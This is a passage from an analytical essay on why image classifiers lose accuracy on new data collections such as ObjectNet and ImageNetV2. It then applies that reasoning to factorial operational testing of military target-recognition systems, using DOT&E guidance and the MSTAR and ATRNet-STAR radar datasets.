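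The best three networks score 9 to 11 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the six networks in the original study lost 40 to 45 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the new tests used only the 113 shared classes for ObjectNet but all 1,000 classes for ImageNet. The shared classes were slightly harder than average for the older networks, so a matched comparison might give a slightly smaller drop. The new tests also used larger images, up to 512 by 512 pixels, which should help with small objects.

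These scores do not fit a single scale. DINOv3 beats AM-RADIO by only 0.4 points on ImageNet but by 10.6 on ObjectNet. If each network had one level of skill, two networks that are nearly equal on one set would be nearly equal on the other, unless the line was very steep, and here its slope would have to be about 16.

The mix of classes could distort such comparisons. ImageNet has many animals and ObjectNet has only household objects, so a network that is unusually good with animals would look stronger on ImageNet. But DINOv3 is also better than AM-RADIO at identifying species, scoring 89.8% against 83.7% on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plants and animals. A weakness with animals that lowers its ImageNet score is therefore unlikely to explain DINOv3's lead on ObjectNet.

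Captions do not explain the difference either. Earlier comparisons found that only CLIP and similar networks departed from the line, which suggested that learning from text was the reason. But DINOv3 scores 79.0% on ObjectNet without captions, higher than the 71.9% of EVA-CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. The two networks also differ in size, design and training pictures, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

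Some of the test pictures may have been in the training data. DINOv3's training data came from about 17 billion pictures in public Instagram posts, plus several research collections, including ImageNet. ImageNetV2's pictures were on Flickr for years before the test set existed, so a web-scale collection could easily include them, sometimes with a caption that names the object. ObjectNet's pictures were new in 2019, but anyone can now download them. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around each picture so that people could trace copies in training sets.

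Leaked pictures probably did not inflate the ImageNetV2 scores much relative to ImageNet, since the newer networks are still close to the old line. This check would miss leaks that raised both scores. It also does not rule out an effect on ObjectNet, where leaked pictures could lift a network above the line.

Volkov and colleagues report ImageNet scores from 2026 for multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, but no accuracies for ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On pictures that contain at least one ImageNet class, GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% with the original labels and 77.6% with corrected ones, while DINOv3 scored 86.5% and 87.7%. The correction raised GPT-5.4's score about four times as much, which suggests that part of the apparent skill on ImageNet is familiarity with how its images were labelled. That familiarity would help less on a set that other people labelled.

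### Are the hard pictures hard for people?

If ObjectNet's pictures were harder in general, people should do worse on them too. The seven annotators in Barbu and colleagues' pilot study reached about 95%, and the pictures they consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of an object or views that obscure its shape. The annotators could list everything they saw, whereas a classifier gets credit only for its first answer, so their 15-point lead over Perception Encoder is only a rough comparison. The study also had no comparable human score for ImageNet.

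Recht and colleagues compared old and new CIFAR-10 pictures. They took the roughly 5% of each set that the fewest classifiers got right, 500 old pictures and 115 new ones. Nine graduate students labelled them in random order, without knowing which set each came from. They scored between 67 and 85% on the old pictures and between 71 and 84% on the new ones. On average, they did 0.8 percentage points better on the new pictures.

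With 115 new pictures, this test could have missed a difference of several points. It also covers only part of the classifiers' errors. A typical network got about 15% of the new pictures wrong, so most of its errors were outside the hardest 5%.

The viewing-time study by Mayo and colleagues was much larger. They chose 50 classes that both sets share and 2,500 pictures from each set, cropped each picture to its object, and showed it at six durations between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. A scrambled image followed immediately to interrupt visual processing, and the viewer then picked one of 50 names. Seven people saw each picture at each duration. The study measured a picture's difficulty as the shortest duration at which more than half of them picked the right name.

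By this measure, the two sets were about equally hard. People showed no accuracy gap between them, but networks did. The table compares ResNet-152 with a large version of CLIP on pictures that took people equally long to recognise. In each cell, the first figure is for ImageNet and the second for ObjectNet.

| Viewing time that people needed | ResNet-152 | CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | 93.8%, 85.5% | 98.1%, 97.4% |
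| 50 milliseconds | 96.4%, 83.8% | 97.1%, 93.8% |
| 100 milliseconds | 93.7%, 68.7% | 92.6%, 88.7% |
| 150 milliseconds | 86.8%, 60.4% | 91.0%, 81.3% |
| 250 milliseconds | 78.5%, 46.0% | 86.0%, 78.2% |
| 10 seconds | 72.7%, 30.7% | 72.3%, 70.1% |

Both networks do worse on pictures that people need longer to recognise, so human and machine difficulty overlap. But ResNet-152 is less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet in every row, by 8 points for the easiest pictures and 42 for the hardest. Each row compares pictures that are equally difficult for people, so human difficulty cannot explain these losses. In the last row, the two networks are equally accurate on ImageNet but 39 points apart on ObjectNet, which is also inconsistent with a single scale of difficulty.

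Part of ResNet-152's drop may be an artefact of its retraining. Mayo and colleagues retrained it for the 50 classes with pictures from ImageNet's training and validation sets, and they also took their ImageNet test pictures from the validation set. If the retraining included some of the test pictures, ResNet-152's ImageNet scores are too high. They did not retrain CLIP. Any overlap would not directly affect the ObjectNet scores, which are higher for CLIP than for ResNet-152 in every row.

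The finding about people also has limits. The team picked ObjectNet pictures in which the cropped object was centred and clear but used every ImageNet validation picture in the chosen classes, which could have made ObjectNet look easier than it is. Cropping removed most of the clutter and background, so people may still find whole ObjectNet photographs harder to make sense of.

### Explaining a drop or measuring it

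In the difficulty model, the only evidence that ImageNetV2 is harder is that classifiers do worse on it, so saying that accuracy fell because mean difficulty rose only restates the drop. The accuracies also do not determine how much the mean rose, because a rise of 0.5 with σ = 1 produces the same line as a rise of 0.35 with σ = 0 or 0.79 with σ = 2.

Difficulty can explain a drop only if it is measured without using the classifiers' results. Selection frequency is one such measure, and it accounted for about 8 of the 11.7 points lost on ImageNetV2. Much of the remainder after matching the collection procedure therefore comes from pictures that are also less obvious to people. Viewing time is another such measure, and it appears to account for almost none of the drop on ObjectNet, because ObjectNet and ImageNet have nearly the same mix of viewing times. Most of the remainder on ObjectNet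 seems to come from something that older networks had trouble with and people did not.

Even an independent measure of difficulty does not explain what makes a picture hard. Mayo and colleagues tried to predict whether a picture needed a short, medium or long viewing time from three properties of a network: how early in training it learned the picture, how many layers it needed to reach its answer, and how small a change to the picture would alter that answer. The prediction was right 47.7% of the time, which is better than chance but leaves most of the differences between pictures unexplained.

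ObjectNet's pictures have not changed since 2019, so the smaller drop must come from changes in the networks and the way people test them. Rotation, viewpoint and background could still have caused much of the original drop, if newer networks have learned to cope with them. Researchers can check this by running ResNet-152 and DINOv3 on the same pictures, with the same image size and scoring, and using ObjectNet's factor labels to compare their accuracy. If DINOv3's advantage is largest for unusual rotations and viewpoints, the named factors were a major cause of the older network's errors. If the advantage is about as large for upright objects seen from the side, something common to the whole collection more likely caused them.

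## What does the remainder mean for factorial tests of military perception systems?

A large remainder in a factorial test weakens any prediction of accuracy at a new place or in a new campaign, which is often what a military buyer most wants to know. It does not invalidate the test's average score or its estimates of each factor's effect. Armed forces use factorial tests for many kinds of equipment, and they now also have to judge perception systems, which are programs that identify objects from camera, radar or other sensor data.

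### How operational testers use factorial designs

An operational test is meant to show whether a system works when ordinary crews use it under realistic conditions. In the United States, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests for major programs. The Air Force's operational testers were already describing battle conditions as factors and levels before DOT&E issued its guidance. In a briefing, AFOTEC (2009) gave the example of bombing a target, with the aircraft's altitude (5,000 to 25,000 feet) and the type of threat as factors.

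DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010) lists what the director would look for in a test plan: a numerical measure of mission success, the factors that affect it, trials spread over the levels of those factors, and the test's power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Operators and engineers pick the factors at the outset. Later DOT&E guidance tells them to look for conditions they expect to drive performance.

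DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* includes a worked example of a precision-guided weapon used against moving ships. Testers judge the weapon by how far it lands from its aim point. They vary the sun's elevation, the type of target and the side of the target that faces the weapon. Each has four levels, so these three factors alone give 64 combinations. In the earlier phases testers only record the distance to the target, but in the final operational test they vary it deliberately.

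Suppose a program identifies vehicles in pictures taken from an aircraft. Testers vary the light (day or night), the distance (three levels) and the side of the vehicle facing the camera (four levels). That gives 24 cells, with 50 pictures in each, 1,200 in all. The program identifies the vehicle correctly in 90% of the pictures.

The accuracy in a single cell of 50 pictures has a margin of error of about 8.3 points. Testers can narrow this by fitting a model in which the effects of the three factors add up. The model has 7 unknown numbers instead of 24, so each estimate draws on pictures from other cells, and the margin falls to about 4.5 points. This works only if the factors do not interact much. Testers of expensive weapons often run only a chosen fraction of the combinations, which requires stronger assumptions about interactions.

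### Three claims from one test

Suppose the program scores 94% by day and 86% by night. The testers could make three claims from these results, and each depends on something different.

The testers could say that the program recognises 90% of vehicles in pictures like these if the pictures in each cell are a random sample of those they could have taken there. Causes of error that nobody listed, such as dust or mud on the vehicles, then occur about as often in the sample as in the population, so the 90% includes their effects. That population may be narrow, for example ten vehicles on one test range in a dry month. The average also depends on the mix of cells. With accuracy of 86% at night and 94% by day, the expected accuracy for a unit that flies 80% of its missions at night is 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 94, or 87.6%.

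The testers could also report that night lowers accuracy by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points at 600 pictures per level. Random assignment helps keep other factors from distorting this estimate, but testers can't switch from day to night at will. If they fly all the night missions in the last week, after rain, the measured effect of night will include the effect of mud. Alternating day and night flights over several weeks avoids this.

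A collection effect, such as a range whose soil makes every vehicle harder to see, cancels out of the comparison between day and night. If it lowers accuracy to 89% by day and 81% by night, the difference is still 8 points. But a factor's effect can change from one collection to another, as the effect of unusual context did between the two versions of OOD-CV. Night, for example, may affect accuracy differently in a lit town than in a desert.

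Finally, the testers could predict that the program will recognise about 90% of vehicles at another site next year, given the same mix of light, distances and sides. Random sampling and random assignment within the first collection are not enough to support this prediction. Collection effects must also be small, and a test at one site cannot measure them.

### A margin of error for the next collection

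The usual binomial formula puts the 95% margin of error for the 1,200 pictures at 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,200), or 1.7 points. This margin covers only chance variation in which pictures the testers took in this collection.

Suppose that true accuracy in a new collection differs from that in the tested one by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 4 points. The sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.87 points. Combining the two gives

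1.96 × √(0.87² + 4²) = 8.0 points.

The testers should therefore expect between 82% and 98% in the new collection. Taking 12,000 pictures in the first collection instead of 1,200 would shrink the margin for that collection from 1.7 points to 0.5, but the margin for the new one only from 8.0 to 7.9.

The 4 points are an assumption, chosen because about 3.6 points of the ImageNetV2 drop remained after Engstrom and colleagues corrected for selection frequency. A single difference is not enough to estimate a standard deviation well. If such differences are normally distributed with a mean of zero, one difference of 3.6 points is compatible with any standard deviation from about 1.6 points to more than 100.

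The assumption may also be too optimistic. A military user can't count on targets being as easy to recognise as those in the test, so the whole ImageNetV2 drop of 11.7 points may be the better guide. The average difference may not be zero either, since classifiers lost accuracy on both ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. Developers often train and tune a program on data that resemble the test collection, which makes a loss on other data more likely than a gain.

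### MSTAR

Radar researchers have used MSTAR, a collection of images taken under controlled conditions, since the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed picture and works at night and through cloud. The public images show ten types of military vehicle, including tanks and armoured personnel carriers, from all sides. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work.

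Researchers divide tests on MSTAR into standard and extended operating conditions. In the standard test, described in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the radar looks down at the vehicles at 17 degrees below the horizontal for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. The extended tests include steeper views, at 30 and 45 degrees, and other versions of a vehicle. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) explains how such changes can greatly alter a vehicle's radar signature. These conditions are factors in the sense used here, though researchers usually change one at a time.

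Modern networks score about 99% in the standard test. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) notes that the test images show vehicles with the same serial numbers as those in the training images. A network can therefore succeed by recognising one particular tank, and the score does not show how well it would recognise other tanks of the same type.

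The background is a bigger problem. According to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), programs can often name the vehicle even after researchers remove it from the image. In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) took similar results as a sign of bias in MSTAR and built scale models to image by radar in a laboratory. The MSTAR scenes are all flat grassland, but the grass differed between vehicle types in height, density and moisture, which affect the radar echo.

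Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight networks relied on the ground. They split each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, replaced these regions with noise in every combination, and used the Shapley value to divide the network's score for the correct class among the three regions.

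| Network | Share due to the ground | Share due to the vehicle | Accuracy in the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 36% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 98.2% |

Of the eight networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny relied most on the ground and also had the highest accuracy. The shares depend on the kind of noise that replaces a region, so they are not shares of the accuracy. Still, a tester who saw only the last column could not tell which of these networks had learned to recognise vehicles.

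One clue was the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground, which differed between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues rescaled the ground's brightness to remove this clue, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture.

MSTAR controlled the viewing angle carefully but did not assign vehicles to patches of ground at random. The 99% accuracy is a fair average for images from this collection. It does not support predictions for tanks on sand, or even for the same tanks if they swapped patches of ground.

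### ATRNet-STAR

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger collection meant to replace MSTAR. The team works at China's National University of Defense Technology, but the vehicles are civilian, with 40 types of car, bus, truck and special vehicle. A drone imaged them by radar in a city, at a factory, on sandy and stony ground, in woodland and on bare soil, looking down at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The radar used two frequency bands and four polarisations (combinations of the orientations in which it sends and receives waves).

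Liu and colleagues trained ten networks and tested them on a random 30% of the images, then repeated this with training and test sets that had different conditions. The table shows the results for SARATR-X, which was pretrained on other radar images. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| Difference between training and test images | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,000 | 96.4% |
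| Other frequency band | 28,000 | 89.2% |
| Other polarisations | 24,000 | 84.6% |
| Steeper view (trained at 15 degrees) | 24,000 | 39.9% |
| Other sides of the vehicle | 19,000 | 26.4% |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 20,000 | 19.5% |

The smaller training sets explain only part of these losses. In another test, SARATR-X was trained on just 18,000 images spread over all the conditions and still scored 85.2% at distinguishing 50 types (the 40 civilian ones and MSTAR's ten). Most of the 77-point fall in the last row therefore probably comes from the change of scene.

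The scene is a named factor and the test set included scenes that were missing from training, so that fall is not part of the remainder. A team that had collected images only on open ground would have had no scene factor. It would have reported a high score, and new collections from the city and the woodland would have shown an unexplained loss. The difference between collections could then be many times larger than the 4 points assumed above.

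The ranking of the networks also changed. HDANet, which learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, came fifth on the random split with 89.1% but first on the new scenes with 33.6%. The ranking of classifiers had barely changed on ImageNetV2, so a buyer could have used the old scores to choose between them. A buyer who chose a radar network by its score on the random split would have picked SARATR-X, but four of the other nine networks scored higher on the new scenes.

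The random split is also an easy test. The collection's 194,324 images include each view in two map projections and four polarisations, so there are about 24,000 separate views. If the software drew the test images one by one, about 97% had a matching image in the training set that showed the same vehicle from the same pass in another polarisation. Splitting by view, or better by flight, would avoid this.

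Even this collection leaves out some conditions. Liu and colleagues flew mostly between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain. They also describe a single factory, which they visited several times. If each type of scene comes from one site, nobody can tell whether a network fails in woodland generally or only in that particular wood.

### What the guidance for AI asks for

DOT&E's general guidance on factorial tests predates the current kind of perception system. A DOT&E official acknowledged to a committee of experts, in an interview for the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), that the office's proven test designs were not sufficient for systems that use AI. The committee, which was reporting on the US Air Force, considered it certain that such systems will meet conditions in the field that were missing from their training data. Another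 chapter of its report, *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), adds that many models fail in unexpected ways when the sensor data are noisy or incomplete, and that theory does not yet explain these failures well.

The Pentagon has since issued rules for operational tests of AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). They focus on supervised learning, the kind of training used for image classifiers, and exclude generative AI for now. Testers must keep an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. It should represent the conditions of use, include kinds of examples absent from training, and grow over time. Testers must also define what makes a test adequate. Possible criteria are whether the test data contain the same combinations of features as the operational environment, and how much they differ from the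 training data.

A test set can share a collection effect with the training data even when the two have no examples in common. MSTAR's standard test meets the manual's rule against shared examples, yet its test images show the same vehicles on similar ground. The manual addresses this problem more directly by requiring test plans to describe how the test data relate to the training data, for instance through differences in where the data came from. But it sets no minimum number of sites or collections, and does not require testers to estimate how much accuracy varies between them.

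The Pentagon's office for developmental testing, which covers the earlier tests that engineers run while they build a system, published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. It added a guidebook for autonomous systems in September (Department of Defense, 2025). The office, now part of what the government calls the Department of War, says that autonomous systems must be evaluated repeatedly as their abilities grow.

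### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to repeat the collection with different people, places, dates and vehicles. The table shows the effect on the invented test if the testers still took 1,200 pictures in total but spread them over several collections. Because the difference between two collections has a standard deviation of 4 points, each collection varies around the common average with a standard deviation of 4/√2, or 2.8 points.

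| Number of collections | Margin for a new collection if the variation is known | Rough margin if the testers must estimate the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 points | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 7.0 points | 45 points |
| 4 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 12 | 6.0 points | 7 points |

The middle column improves slowly because the new collection will have its own collection effect, however well the testers know the average. Even with unlimited data, the margin would be 5.5 points. More collections mainly improve the last column. Two collections are almost useless for estimating the variation, while a dozen give a usable figure.

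Each collection is expensive. For ATRNet-STAR, eight people gathered the data over six months, then 14 labellers and two inspectors worked for about four months. The team had to hire vehicles and sites, get permission to fly and wait for suitable weather. Twelve small collections need no more labelling than one large one, but they multiply the travel and set-up.

Testers with several sites and vehicles should also analyse them as samples from larger populations. In a random-effects model, the log odds of a correct answer are the sum of the factor effects, a site effect and an effect of the individual vehicle:

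log odds = average + factor effects + site effect + vehicle effect.

The model estimates how much site and vehicle effects vary and includes that variation in its predictions for new sites. The analysis takes almost no resources, but it needs enough sites and vehicles, and it usually produces wider margins of error than program managers want.

The same reasoning applies within a single collection. If the 50 pictures in each cell of the invented test come from one pass over one vehicle, they are not 50 independent trials. If the correlation between results from the same pass is 0.1, the 1,200 pictures carry as much information as 1,200 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 200, independent ones, and the margin for the overall average grows from 1.7 points to 4.1. Flying more passes and taking fewer pictures on each would narrow the margin more than taking more pictures per pass.

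An easier measure is to record conditions that testers cannot control, as in the example of the guided weapon. Soil moisture, dust, vehicle serial numbers and sensor settings are easy to note during a test but may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. If accuracy turns out to depend on soil moisture, the testers can adjust their prediction for a wetter site, and part of the remainder becomes a composition share. But because nobody assigned the moisture at random, accuracy may actually depend on something else that varies with it. This method also misses any condition that nobody thought to record.

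Combinatorial testing, which the Pentagon manual recommends, reduces the number of combinations to test. Thirteen factors with three levels each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 27 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of levels from different factors at least once. In ordinary software, one trial of each may be enough to expose a fault. A classifier can get one picture right and the next one wrong under the same combination, so each combination needs many pictures. A set of 27 combinations can also miss failures that occur only when three conditions coincide, and like any factorial design, it includes only factors that somebody named.

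Rendered images would make it easier to cover more combinations, and the manual allows synthetic data in the independent test set. However, the results on PUG suggest that rendering can introduce a large collection effect of its own.

Testing can also continue after the system enters service, when a few dozen pictures from the new site can give a better estimate of accuracy there than thousands from other sites. In the invented example, 54 randomly chosen and correctly labelled pictures from the new site would give a margin of 8 points, the same as the prediction from 1,200 pictures taken elsewhere.

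The labels are difficult to get because a crew that sees a vehicle on its screen may never learn what it was. The manual requires testers to help detect data drift, a change in the incoming data, and some methods can detect it without labels. But a change can be too small to notice in individual images and still lower accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10.1.

The National Academies committee lists other difficulties. Aircraft must record their sensor data in a usable form and send them back, but wartime connections may be too slow for this. In 2023, the Air Force units that operate such systems had no staff or equipment for monitoring and retraining them. If a system fails in service, the first evidence may be a mistake with serious consequences, so testing in use can't replace a test at several sites beforehand.

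### What factorial tests were meant to do

Defenders of factorial tests can reply that nobody designed them to list every cause of failure. In a memo on misuse of the method, DOT&E (2013) stressed that an operational test should determine how factors affect the mission, and that checking whether a system meets a required score is only a smaller part of this. Testers use random assignment because they know they cannot list every cause. Experimenters have also long grouped trials into blocks, such as sites or days, to keep differences between the blocks from distorting the comparison.

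This reply is right about averages and factor effects, and also that dropping the factors would make matters worse. An unplanned test with the same number of pictures from the same site would have the same collection effect, and it would not show that the program does worse at night. The remainder is a reason to add sites to a factorial design and treat site as another factor.

But the decision to field a system depends on how it will perform in the places where it will be used. If officials read 90% plus or minus 1.7 points as a forecast for those places, they are using the test for a purpose its design does not support, whatever the testers intended.

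Engineers understand the physics of a falling bomb, so they can name most of the conditions that matter and expect the miss distance to change smoothly between the tested altitudes. A trained network, however, may rely on clues that no expert would list. Specialists choosing factors for a test of tank recognition would think of viewing angle, distance and camouflage, but probably not of how wet the grass was under each tank on the day of the training flights.

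### From household photographs to military sensors

The losses on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 are a poor guide to how large a loss a military tester should expect with a particular sensor. A military developer can train and test with the same model of sensor that the system will use, which removes one source of variation. Radar supplies its own illumination, so it does not depend on daylight. But a vehicle's radar signature changes sharply with viewing angle, as the ATRNet-STAR results show, and some military vehicles look much more alike than a mug and a chair.

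The classifier is also only part of a military system. Combining several looks at the same vehicle may correct an error. If there are two possible answers, each look is wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three looks is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all the errors come from an unfamiliar background, the three looks will tend to fail together and the vote will help little. DOT&E asks for measures of success in the whole mission, and how much a loss of 10 points in classification accuracy matters there depends on what the crew does with the answer.

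A random-effects model assumes that the next site comes from the same population as the tested ones. Nobody arranged ObjectNet's kitchens to defeat a particular network, but an enemy who learns that a program fails in woodland will park in the woods, and may add nets or decoys. A margin of error based on ordinary variation between sites does not cover an opponent who picks the combination of conditions where the system performs worst, or creates a new one. Testers also need people who try to deceive the system, and the Pentagon manual requires such tests separately from the estimate of average performance.
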